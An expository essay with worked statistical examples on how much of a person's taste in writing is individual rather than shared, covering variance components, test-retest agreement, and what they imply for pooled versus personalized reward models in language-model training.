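# How much of a person's writing preference is individual rather than shared

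## The question and the terms it needs

People differ in how they write and in which texts they enjoy. Some of these differences belong to the person and last for years, while others depend on the genre, the occasion or the reader's mood. Each reader also shares much of their taste with most other readers. Psychologists who collect ratings, linguists who identify authors and engineers who train language models have each measured part of this. The engineers have the most immediate use for an answer, because they fit one model to the judgments of many people and then give that model to everyone.

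Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about statistics and AI, said in a forum comment that hardly anyone knows how much of the variance in such judgments comes from individual differences. He had asked the developer of a major new image generator, who had no idea and seemed never to have wondered how well a model could do without personalization. The next night, a senior person at a language-model company gave him the same answer. Gwern also suspected that many dataset creators discard the record of who gave which rating. Without that record, nobody can calculate afterwards how much of the variance is individual.

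Two conversations are weak evidence about an industry, but the published work suggests the same thing. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes most current methods as assuming a single underlying standard and treating disagreement among raters as noise. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in November 2026, lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal as an open question.

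In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* (2024), Gwern complains that "preference learning" research predicts mass popularity and little else. A commenter on the essay was more hopeful, noting that builders of image generators train a scoring model on large numbers of human quality labels, and that a well-trained one comes "pretty close to most human judgements". The commenter thought the same should work for prose, given enough verdicts from editors and literary scouts, but granted that this teaches a model only one aesthetic and that readers who agree about dreadful prose still differ over the finer points. Gwern replied that there is no single quality to approximate. He argued that hiring better judges changes whose taste is averaged but still produces an average, and compared this to a science of food that pronounces the Big Mac the ideal meal.

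Much of this disagreement depends on how many drafts the scorer chooses from. Neither side had a figure for the correlation between the pooled score and one reader's own score, but suppose it is 0.7 across all the texts a model could produce, with both scores normally distributed. If the better of two drafts is chosen by pooled score, the reader gets a text about 0.39 standard deviations above average on her own scale, against 0.56 if she had chosen for herself. If the best of 10,000 is chosen, she gets about 2.7 against 3.85. Her loss is almost seven times larger, though the correlation is the same. So a pooled scorer can be close to most people's judgment, as the other writer said, and still, under heavy optimization, select texts that each of them likes much less than the ones they would have chosen.

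### From many judgments to one default style

The basic data are preference pairs, each consisting of two texts and a record of which one a reader chose. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, from two different chatbots. The only way to rank them is to ask somebody, because neither is correct in the way that an answer naming a president is. Developers collect such choices in bulk, mostly from paid annotators, since people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

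From the pairs a developer fits a reward model, which gives every text a score so that preferred texts score higher. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. If two texts have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. $r$ depends on the text and the request that prompted it, but not on who is reading, so even if a thousand annotators made the choices, the fit produces a single scale.

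Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write texts that score well, with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting far from the model it started as. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that the best policy under this objective can favor the majority's text far more heavily than the raters do. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a text, that policy produces it with a probability proportional to $p^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the starting model. If two texts were equally likely at the start, raters split 80–20 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of four to one are raised to the tenth power, which is about a million to one, and the majority's text appears 99.9999% of the time. Typical values of $\beta$ run from 0.01 to 0.1. At the low end of that range, if raters split 51–49 between two equally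 likely synonyms, the model uses the preferred one 98% of the time. These figures describe the optimum of the objective, and real training may stop short of it, but it still pushes the model toward the majority's preference.

Pooling explains only part of the loss of diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of training. The version trained on the reasoning of just two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning while learning to imitate examples, and another 4 points in the preference training that followed. The version trained on a broader set of examples lost 38% at the imitation stage and 23 points in preference training. On story prompts, sixteen samples from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, while sixteen from either finished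 model amounted to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

Readers may also share a liking for conventional writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators favour responses that already have high probability under the base model, even when the responses are matched on correctness, and more data does not remove this preference. That would be shared taste, and a reward model that captured it would be working as intended.

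### What a personal model adds

A population model is a reward model or language model fitted to everyone's pooled judgments and used for everyone. A personal model has parameters, or material in its prompt, that come from one person's data. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes personalization as letting the same response receive different rewards for different users. The most common method, according to the paper, is to put the user's past comparisons into the prompt and have the reward model infer the user's preferences from them. Another method is to include a description of the reader in the scoring formula. In one version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is $v^\top \Theta\, \phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the text, $v$ is a list of numbers describing the reader, and $\Theta$ is a fitted table of how each fact about the reader changes the weight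 on each feature of the text. Ornament can then raise the score for one reader and lower it for another.

That last case is a reversal, where a reader prefers the opposite of what readers in general prefer. Reversals matter because they can change which of two texts a reader chooses. Someone who prefers plain prose, but slightly less strongly than readers in general, will still choose the same text as they do, so a personal model can't improve the prediction of that choice.

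The case for modeling individual preferences is that an average may describe nobody. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, argues that a model fitted to pooled ratings matches an average rater who corresponds to no actual annotator, and that its accuracy for individuals can suffer even when its overall accuracy is high. But one person supplies very little data compared with a crowd, so a personal model can easily do worse. The quantity to measure is the personalization gain, which is how much better a personal model predicts or pleases its person than a population model trained on the same pooled data. Outsiders judge this gain poorly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of responses personalized for someone else, and reward models fitted to human ratings reached a rank correlation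 of only about 0.3 with those ratings.

### Writing, reading and being written for

"Writing preference" covers at least three things that people often confuse: how a person writes, what they like to read, and what they want an assistant to write in their name. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines writing style, the first of these, as an author's unique habits of word choice, sentence structure and paragraph structure. Stylometry is the quantitative study of such habits. Linguists call one person's distinct version of a language an idiolect.

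Consider a hospital administrator who answers email in six words and spends her evenings reading long, ornate novels. A model trained on her sent mail would learn to be curt, and would be a very poor guide to what she should read next. One trained on her novels would write emails strange enough to worry her colleagues. Neither source shows how she wants an assistant to draft her email. Her emails would look the same whether she is terse because she has forty messages to clear before lunch or because she thinks email ought to be terse. If she is just short of time, she might be glad to send something warmer that she didn't have to type.

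The example isn't quite fair, because it changes the register, the kind of language that goes with a situation, as well as the role. A fairer comparison would set the emails she writes against the emails she likes to receive, and the gap might be smaller. Most existing data can't be used to measure that gap, because the usual preference pair records an annotator's choice between two chatbot answers, which is a judgment made as a reader and at work. Lambert asks whether professional annotators who are given instructions about what to prefer follow those instructions or their own values.

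### Individual compared with what

The answer to "How individual is taste in writing?" depends on what the individual part is a share of. Suppose the spread in a set of story ratings divides into 40 parts shared taste, 10 parts personal taste (a reader's lasting departures from the shared view) and 50 parts occasion noise (variation that would not reappear if the same reader judged the same story again). Personal taste is then 10% of the total spread, or 20% of the lasting part. If the weak stories are removed, the remaining ones differ less in ways readers agree on. Suppose shared taste drops to 10 parts while the other two stay the same. Personal taste is now 14% of the total and half of the lasting part, even though no reader's taste has changed. This is probably a large part of why the two commenters talked past each other, since one was thinking about telling good prose from dreadful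 and Gwern was thinking about the top of the range.

The rate at which readers disagree can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether their preferences differ. Suppose the residents of two towns compare a plain text with an ornate one. In Northtown, 80% of readers always choose the plain text and 20% always choose the ornate one. In Southtown, every reader has the same mild preference and picks the plain text 80% of the time. Both towns produce the same pooled record, 80 to 20, and in both, two readers drawn at random disagree about 32% of the time. Yet a perfect personal model would raise accuracy from 80% to 100% in Northtown and gain nothing in Southtown. Asking the same readers again would reveal the difference, because all of them would repeat their choice in Northtown but only 68% would in Southtown.

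Real disagreement rates are in this region. Slocum and colleagues give 37% for a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, and add that researchers think much of it is random. Gwern cites rates of up to 35% on simple summarization, and objects to the researchers who took that as a reason to let models stand in for human judges. He is right that the figure does not show that the disagreement is noise, but it does not show that it is personal taste either. Raters can also differ for stable reasons that have little to do with taste. *PEBS* notes that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80 for a text they like equally well.

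To measure the individual part of writing preference, researchers have to split ratings into their components, have readers judge the same texts twice, and see how agreement varies with the kind of text. They also have to find the features that distinguish writers and check that these persist across topics, genres and time. Finally, they have to test whether writing samples or stated preferences predict a person's choices, whether a personal model outperforms a population model on the same data, and whether the person likes the personal model's output.

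## Splitting judgments into shared taste, personal taste and noise

Suppose a reader gives a story 7 out of 9. Perhaps most people like the story, perhaps she rates everything highly, perhaps it suits her in particular, or perhaps she was in a good mood. A standard statistical model treats the rating as a sum of these parts. For reader $i$, text $j$ and occasion $k$,

$$x_{ijk} = c + t_j + r_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

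The constant $c$ is the average of all the ratings. The text effect $t_j$ is how far above or below that average readers in general rate text $j$, and the variance of the text effects measures shared taste. The reader effect $r_i$ is how high or low reader $i$ rates everything. The reader-by-text effect $p_{ij}$ is how much higher or lower reader $i$ consistently rates text $j$ than the text effect and reader effect would predict, and its variance measures personal taste. The occasion noise $e_{ijk}$ is the remainder, which takes a new value each time the reader rates the text.

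Readers can differ widely in the average score they give. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ways of collecting experts' aesthetic judgments. Its annotators' mean scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the annotator who averaged 2.30 disliked the material or was just strict.

Preference pairs avoid this problem. When reader $i$ chooses between texts $j$ and $l$, the choice depends on the difference between her two impressions:

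$$(t_j - t_l) + (p_{ij} - p_{il}) + \text{noise}$$

A strict reader and a generous one with the same tastes make the same choice between two texts, because each reader's effect would raise or lower both ratings equally and so cancels. But the choice doesn't show whether a reader liked either text.

### A worked table

Three invented readers rate four short texts from 1 to 9, and rate them again a month later. Each cell holds both ratings.

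| | Sermon | Letter | Ghost story | Recipe | Reader's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 6 | 7, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4, 2 | 9, 9 | 6, 8 | 5, 5 | 6 |
| Chloe | 1, 1 | 5, 7 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 4 |
| Text's mean | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The sermon's text effect is −2 and the letter's is +2. Ben's reader effect is +1 and Chloe's is −1. Adding the text and reader effects to the overall average of 5 gives each reader's expected score for a text if personal taste did not exist. Ana's expected score for the sermon is 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, but she gave it an average of 5, so her personal departure is +2. The recipe also adds to the personal part, even though all three readers gave it a 5 both times, because the expected score was 6 for Ben and 4 for Chloe.

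The squared distances of the 24 ratings from the overall mean add up to 100. Text effects account for 48 of this, reader effects for 16, reader-by-text departures for 24 and differences between a reader's two ratings of the same text for 12. As percentages, the first three figures are too high, because averaging two noisy ratings still leaves some noise in them. The usual correction starts by dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it, to get a mean square.

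| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (shared taste) | 48 | 3 | 16 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Reader | 16 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Reader by text (personal taste) | 24 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Occasion noise | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1.0 | 20% |

The variances can be calculated from the bottom row up. The noise variance is 1. The reader-by-text mean square is the noise variance plus twice the personal variance, because each reader rated each text twice, so 4 = 1 + 2 × 1.5. The text mean square is the reader-by-text mean square plus six times the text variance, because each text has six ratings, so 16 = 4 + 6 × 2. The reader mean square is the reader-by-text mean square plus eight times the reader variance, because each reader gave eight ratings, so 8 = 4 + 8 × 0.5.

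If the readers had rated each text only once, the last two rows would have merged into a single remainder of 50%. That remainder could be all personal taste or all noise, and adding more readers or texts would not show which.

In the table, readers in general rate the ghost story two points above the sermon, while Ana's average rating is one point higher for the sermon. But with a noise variance of 1, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 1, so this apparent reversal could easily be luck. The same problem is common in real data, where a study can show that personal taste exists in a group of readers but leave nearly every individual instance of it in doubt.

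Some readers use the whole rating scale and others stay near the middle. This adds to the personal part even when it doesn't reflect a difference in what people prefer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. If all readers ranked the texts identically, but half stretched every text's distance from the average by 50% and the other half shrank it by 50%, the model would still assign a fifth of the variance in $t$ and $p$ to personal taste.

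### Why a reliable average does not show shared taste

For decades psychologists reported that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, and they supported this with high values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that they had misread it. Alpha depends on how well two raters agree and also on how many raters there are. If the average correlation between two raters is $\bar r$, and all of $n$ raters use the scale about equally widely,

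$$\text{alpha} = \frac{n\,\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

When the average correlation between raters is only 0.10, ten raters give an alpha of 0.53 and eighty give 0.90. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) asked students how much strangers' faces resembled their own mother or father, a question on which people have no reason to agree. The average correlation between raters was 0.08, yet ten raters still gave an alpha of 0.48. By the formula, eighty would have given about 0.87.

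Alpha measures the reliability of the panel's average, meaning how closely it would match the average from another panel of the same size. A developer training a population model has good reason to want a high alpha, since the model has to learn the pooled score. But a precisely measured average can still predict an individual reader's judgments poorly.

Hönekopp's remedy was to have people rate the same faces twice and to estimate the variances in the model above. He then calculated what he called a beholder index, the personal share of the part that lasts. It has two versions, because researchers disagree about the reader effect:

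$$b_1 = \frac{V_p}{V_p + V_t} \qquad\qquad b_2 = \frac{V_p + V_r}{V_p + V_t + V_r}$$

$V_t$, $V_r$ and $V_p$ are the variances of the text, reader and reader-by-text effects, with faces in place of texts. The first version, $b_1$, treats a rater's tendency to score high or low as a habit of using the scale. The second, $b_2$, counts it as taste, because someone who gives every face a low score may really find people less attractive. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, $b_1$ is 0.43 and $b_2$ is 0.50.

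Across three experiments with different sets of faces and raters, Hönekopp found private taste about as powerful as shared taste. In the first experiment, $b_1$ was 0.49. According to Kramer and colleagues, he showed that such an even split can occur with an alpha of 0.95. The split depends somewhat on which version of the index is used. For women judging men's faces, he found 0.37 on the first version and 0.53 on the second.

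The shared fraction of taste can also be estimated from correlations alone. Under the model, the correlation between two raters is the share of variance due to shared taste, and the correlation between a rater's first and second ratings is the share due to shared and personal taste together. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives the shared fraction of taste, excluding noise. For judgments of how dominant a face looks, Kramer and colleagues found correlations of 0.37 between raters and 0.62 within them, which gives a shared fraction of 60%. Their variance components give only 45%. Differences in how widely people use the scale would produce a gap in this direction, because they affect variance components but not correlations. With ten raters, the gap could also be due to chance.

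### Faces, paintings and voices

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to art. They showed 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. The women first saw each picture for two seconds, to get a sense of the range, then rated each on a seven-point scale, and came back a week later to do it again. Half of them rated by their own taste, with these results:

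| Share of total variance | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Picture (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater by picture (personal taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Effects of the session | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Remaining noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

For the paintings $b_1$ is 0.74, and for the faces it is 0.36. The same people, using the same scale in the same week, were about twice as individual in their judgments of abstract art as in their judgments of faces. This difference would have been easy to miss from alpha, which was high for both, at 0.92 for the paintings and above 0.98 for the faces. Alpha was high for the paintings even though two raters correlated at only about 0.2.

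Leder and colleagues gave no margins of error for these shares because they knew of no adequate method, and their raters were all young women. But they picked a hundred paintings that differed widely in how much a pilot group liked them, which should have increased shared taste. The large personal share therefore isn't the result of using paintings of similar appeal.

The other half of the women rated each picture as they thought people in general would, which is close to what a conscientious annotator may try to do. The personal share fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 for the paintings and from 0.36 to 0.27 for the faces. The two groups' average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98, so the women had a good idea of the common standard. For the paintings, the correlation was 0.64, and the noise in the ratings rose from 23% to 31%. It seems that people can set aside some of their own taste when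 they know what others like, but that they mostly have to guess with abstract art.

Estimates for faces vary from study to study. Kramer and colleagues found a $b_1$ of 0.31 for the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces. They suggested that their student raters had more to agree about because the faces covered a wider range of ages than Hönekopp's. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* tested this kind of explanation and found that more diverse faces increased the shared variance, as did asking for yes-or-no answers instead of ratings on a scale with many points. A percentage from one study therefore applies only to its own stimuli and form of question, so a figure for prose has to be measured on prose.

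The choice between the two indices can matter as much as the choice of stimuli. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports a $b_1$ of between 0.59 and 0.75, depending on the style of singing or speech, and a $b_2$ of between 0.80 and 0.90. For opera, $b_1$ is 0.61 and $b_2$ is 0.89. $b_2$ is probably the better index for studying whether people enjoy opera, while $b_1$ is the right one for predicting which of two recordings a listener will choose, because the reader effect is the same for both recordings and cancels.

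If the effects are normally distributed, these shares also imply how often a reader's lasting preference between two randomly chosen items goes against the general preference. The probability is $\arccos(\sqrt{s})/\pi$, where $s$ is the shared fraction of $V_t + V_p$. It is 25% for an even split, and Leder and colleagues' shares give about 20% for faces and 33% for abstract paintings. With an even split, the correlation between the shared score and a reader's own lasting score is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.7, the value supposed earlier for a reader choosing among drafts. These figures are calculated from the model, and they overstate how often readers go against the general preference to the extent that $V_p$ comes from differences in how widely people use the scale.

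### The same split for choices

Preference pairs have no scale, so Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, restate the variance model for one pair at a time. A choice of text A scores +1 and a choice of text B scores −1. Each reader has an average score $m$, which she would approach if she judged the pair many times without remembering her earlier answers. A reader with $m = 0.6$ chooses A 80% of the time, and a reader with $m = 0$ chooses each text half the time. The average of $m$ over all readers is $\mu$, the general preference. The variance of $m$ over readers is $\tau$, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement.

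Two answers scored this way have a product of −1 if they differ and +1 if they match, so the chance that they differ is one minus the average product, divided by two. For two different readers the average product is $\mu^2$. For one reader asked twice it is the average of $m^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting one chance from the other gives

$$D_{\text{different readers}} - D_{\text{same reader}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

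Here $D$ is the rate of disagreement. In both Northtown and Southtown, different readers disagree 32% of the time. Northtown's readers never contradict themselves, so $\tau$ is 0.64. Southtown's readers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, so $\tau$ is zero.

The identity assumes that a reader's second answer is independent of her first, apart from her taste. If half the readers in Southtown repeated their first answers from memory, self-disagreement would fall to 16% and $\tau$ would appear to be 0.32, even though all readers there have the same taste. Saravanan and colleagues add that stable disagreements can also come from annotators understanding the instructions differently, and $\tau$ includes those disagreements too.

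A single anonymous choice from each reader contains much less information. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such data determine $\mu$ and nothing else. They illustrate this with three imaginary populations that all split 50–50 when each person must choose once. In the first, everyone has a preference when choosing, but it changes at random from moment to moment. In the second, nobody has a preference, and people pick arbitrarily because the form requires an answer. In the third, half the readers always prefer A and the other half always prefer B.

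| Population | Choose A, when forced | Give the same answer twice | Use a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences that change at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No preferences | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Anonymous choices look the same, however many are collected, whether readers fall into camps with settled preferences, have preferences that change, or have no preference. Telling these three populations apart requires both asking each reader twice and offering a "no preference" option. Asking twice identifies the settled camps, and the "no preference" option separates readers whose preferences change from readers who have none.

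Lopsided results are ambiguous too. If 80% of forced choices go to one text, $\tau$ could be anything from zero to 0.64, and up to 40% of the answers could be hidden ties. At that upper limit, 60% of readers prefer the popular text, nobody prefers the other, and the tied 40% split evenly between them. This assumes that people without a preference choose each text equally often. If they tend to choose whichever text they saw first, the results also misstate the general preference, unless the researcher has balanced the order of the texts.

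The "no preference" option brings back a kind of reader effect. When annotators could declare a tie in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some never did and one did in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of them probably could not see a difference, while others were perhaps reluctant to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same people twice with the option available would reveal whether declaring ties is a stable habit in particular readers.

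Measuring $\tau$ for a single pair takes many readers. If the true $\tau$ is 0.16, the general preference is 0.2 and a hundred readers each judge the pair twice, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily come out near zero. The identity also holds for averages over pairs, so a study in which each reader repeats a few dozen different comparisons can estimate the average $\tau$ far more precisely than the $\tau$ of any single pair.

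### When lasting disagreement leaves nothing to gain

Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting better feedback when ties are common. When ties are rare, they suggest personalizing if $\tau$ is above a threshold (0.15 in their simulations) and otherwise treating the disagreement as noise. This rule is a reasonable first filter, but $\tau$ doesn't determine how much a personal model can gain.

Suppose readers fall into two equally large groups, everyone in a group has the same $m$, and $\tau$ is 0.16. The groups then lie 0.4 above and below the general preference. If the general preference is 0.2, one group has $m = 0.6$ and chooses A 80% of the time, while the other has $m = -0.2$ and chooses A 40% of the time. A population model does best by always predicting A, which is right 60% of the time. A personal model given each reader's group predicts A for the first group and B for the second.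 It is right 80% of the time for the first and 60% for the second, or 70% overall, so the personalization gain is ten percentage points.

If the general preference is instead 0.45 and $\tau$ is unchanged, the groups have $m = 0.85$ and $m = 0.05$, and choose A 92.5% and 52.5% of the time. The groups differ as much as before, but both lean toward A, so the best prediction for everyone is A. The population model and the personal model are both right 72.5% of the time, so the gain is zero. Following the rule would mean personalizing in both cases.

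In general, the best population guess is right with probability $(1 + |\mu|)/2$ and the best personal guess with probability $(1 + \overline{|m|})/2$, where $\overline{|m|}$ is the average strength of readers' preferences regardless of direction. The largest possible gain is therefore

$$\frac{\overline{|m|} - |\mu|}{2}$$

This gain is zero unless some readers lean toward A and others toward B, and $\mu$ and $\tau$ together do not determine it. If a fifth of readers always choose A and the rest choose at random, the general preference is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.16, as in the first example, but nobody leans toward B, so the gain is zero instead of ten points. Asking every reader twice could not distinguish these two populations. A third answer would barely help, since 30% of readers would choose A all three times in the new population and 28.8% in the old one. However, $\tau$ does limit the gain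 on a pair to at most $(\sqrt{\mu^2 + \tau} - |\mu|)/2$. With $\tau$ at 0.16, this limit is about 12 points when the general preference is 0.2 and about 8 when it is 0.45.

Readers who agree on one pair of texts may still disagree on another. For example, two readers might both like short texts and warm texts, but one gives two points for brevity and one for warmth, while the other gives one for brevity and two for warmth. Both would choose a short, warm letter over a long, cold one, so a personal model would predict their choices no better than a shared one. But given a short, cold letter and a long, warm one, the first reader would choose the short letter and the second the warm one. A test made up of pairs in which one text is better in every respect would therefore show no gain from personalization for these readers, while a test made up of trade-offs would show a large gain.

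## Checking whether readers repeat their own judgments

Differences in readers' tastes show most clearly when they choose between texts that are each better in a different way. These choices are often close, and people often contradict themselves on close choices. A reader may pick a long, warm letter over a short, cold one on Monday and do the opposite on Thursday, so a researcher who recorded only one choice could mistake it for her taste. Researchers measure this consistency by giving people some of the same pairs again and counting how often the two answers match, a rate called test-retest agreement.

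Shvets (2026) observes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that researchers measure annotators' agreement with themselves far less often than their agreement with each other. One reason is probably the time and money involved. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes retesting as the standard method and the time and money it takes as its drawback.

### How to run a retest

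Suppose each reader judges 200 pairs and then repeats 20 of them. If the true agreement rate is 70%, one reader's result has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to show whether she is more consistent than another reader. For the average of 50 readers, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The repeated pairs should be a random sample of the originals. If a researcher repeats the pairs where the first answer looked odd, many of those answers will have been flukes, and readers will seem less consistent than they are.

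The delay between the two judgments should be long enough for readers to forget their answers and short enough that their taste is unlikely to have changed. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, measured how much memory affects repeated ratings. Fifty people rated the beauty of 75 varied photographs twice in one session. Each photograph came with a person's name, and in a separate round the participants saw only the names and rated the photographs from memory. These remembered ratings were only weakly related to the originals. The researchers calculated that without memory, the differences between first and second ratings would have had a standard deviation of 1.00 on the seven-point scale, instead of the 0.91 they observed. Memory was a serious problem when people rated a single image repeatedly, but a small one when they rated nine or more images.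 A name is a weak reminder, however, and a reader may recognize a story from its first line, so prose probably needs a longer gap.

The two texts should also swap positions in some of the repeats. A reader who has no preferences and always clicks on the left-hand text will agree with herself 100% of the time if the order never changes, and 0% if it always does. If a random half of the pairs are swapped, she will agree with herself 50% of the time, the same rate expected from random choices, but researchers can detect her habit by comparing the swapped pairs with the unswapped ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

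A retest has to hide people's earlier answers. Otherwise it would largely measure their willingness to go along with those answers, because people readily accept an answer they believe is theirs. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected response on the explanation page and labeled it as the one selected. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the response they had just rejected. Some explanations matched the original response, though, so those people seem to have remembered what they liked. Wu also never asked anyone to choose again, so the 91% doesn't measure how many choices were arbitrary.

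*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines several of these precautions. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Some pairs contained identical responses, to check that the annotators were paying attention. The researchers describe the repeated ratings as highly stable, though judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference.

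### From agreement to a limit on accuracy

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of AI-written responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either response much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

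This rate limits how well any model can predict these people. Suppose that for each pair a reader has a usual favorite, which she chooses with probability $q$, and that her two answers are otherwise independent. They match if she chooses the favorite twice or the other text twice, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.68$, the square root is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.8. A model that always predicted her favorite would be right 80% of the time, because she departs from her favorites in the other 20% of her judgments. No model could do better on single judgments.

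| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The formula assumes that she is equally consistent on every pair. If her consistency varies, the limit is lower. In the extreme case, she always repeats her choice on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%. Her agreement with herself is still 68%, but even a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. The limit is therefore between 68% and 80%. Calculating separate limits for slight and strong preferences and averaging them lowers the estimate only from 80% to 79%.

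The limit also depends on other assumptions. If participants remembered some of their first answers, the two sets matched too often and the limit is too high. It is too low for judgments made on a single day if some participants changed their minds within the three days. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat. If 8 of the 24 failures were "about the same" answers, participants repeated themselves in 51 of the other 67 comparisons, and the limit for those rises to 86%. The calculation also assumes that the model has no information about the occasion, such as whether the reader is tired.

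The sample is small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which would put the formula's limit between about 68% and 87%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

The conversion matters when someone judges how good a model is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a reward model that predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, and describes this as approaching the participants' 73.9% consistency. That consistency figure measures how often one noisy answer matches another. A model's predictions don't have to be noisy, so by the formula a model could reach about 85% accuracy, and this one may have up to 12 points left to gain.

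A researcher can also raise the limit on a model's accuracy by asking each question more than once. If a reader chooses her favorite 80% of the time, the majority of three answers is her favorite about 90% of the time, so a model that always predicts her favorite would match those majorities about 90% of the time. For ratings, a model's correlation with single ratings can be no higher than the square root of the correlation between first and second ratings. Hönekopp's raters rated faces twice, a week apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, so no model could correlate with their single ratings at more than about 0.86.

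This retest can't show how much of the 80% depends on knowing the individual, because each participant judged responses to her own queries. On a widely used set of chatbot comparisons, annotators disagreed with each other 37% of the time. If they would also contradict themselves 32% of the time, persistent disagreement would be 0.10 by the identity for $\tau$. If all the pairs were also alike, a perfect population model would be right 75.5% of the time and a perfect personal model at most 80%. The two rates come from different people and tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how little a personal model may gain over a population model when readers are this inconsistent.

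### Ratings of pictures and of repeated chatbot replies

When Pombo and colleagues had people rate photographs twice within a session, a model based on the first ratings, with adjustments for each image and person, explained 81% of the variance in the second ratings. This doesn't necessarily make the ratings steadier than judgments that agree 68% of the time, because the photographs ranged from ones that earlier raters had found almost devoid of beauty to ones near the top of the scale, and people can easily give roughly the same rating twice when the items differ that much.

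When items are similar, changing their order between rounds can make people repeat their ratings less consistently. This happened when people rated how squashed a series of ellipses looked. Their ratings also moved toward the rating they had just given and away from the shape they had just seen. Reordering the varied photographs made no detectable difference to consistency, but ten drafts of the same email are probably more like the ellipses. The variance of the noise also grew with the number of images, in proportion to the 0.15 power of that number, so going from nine images to 75 would raise it by about 37%.

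In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) asked people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight paintings or photographs from least to most favorite, twice over two weeks. The most consistent group, 16 undergraduates, moved each picture by an average of 1.07 ranks, compared with 2.63 for random rankings. The youngest children moved pictures by about two ranks and the elderly by about 1.7, though all the age groups were small.

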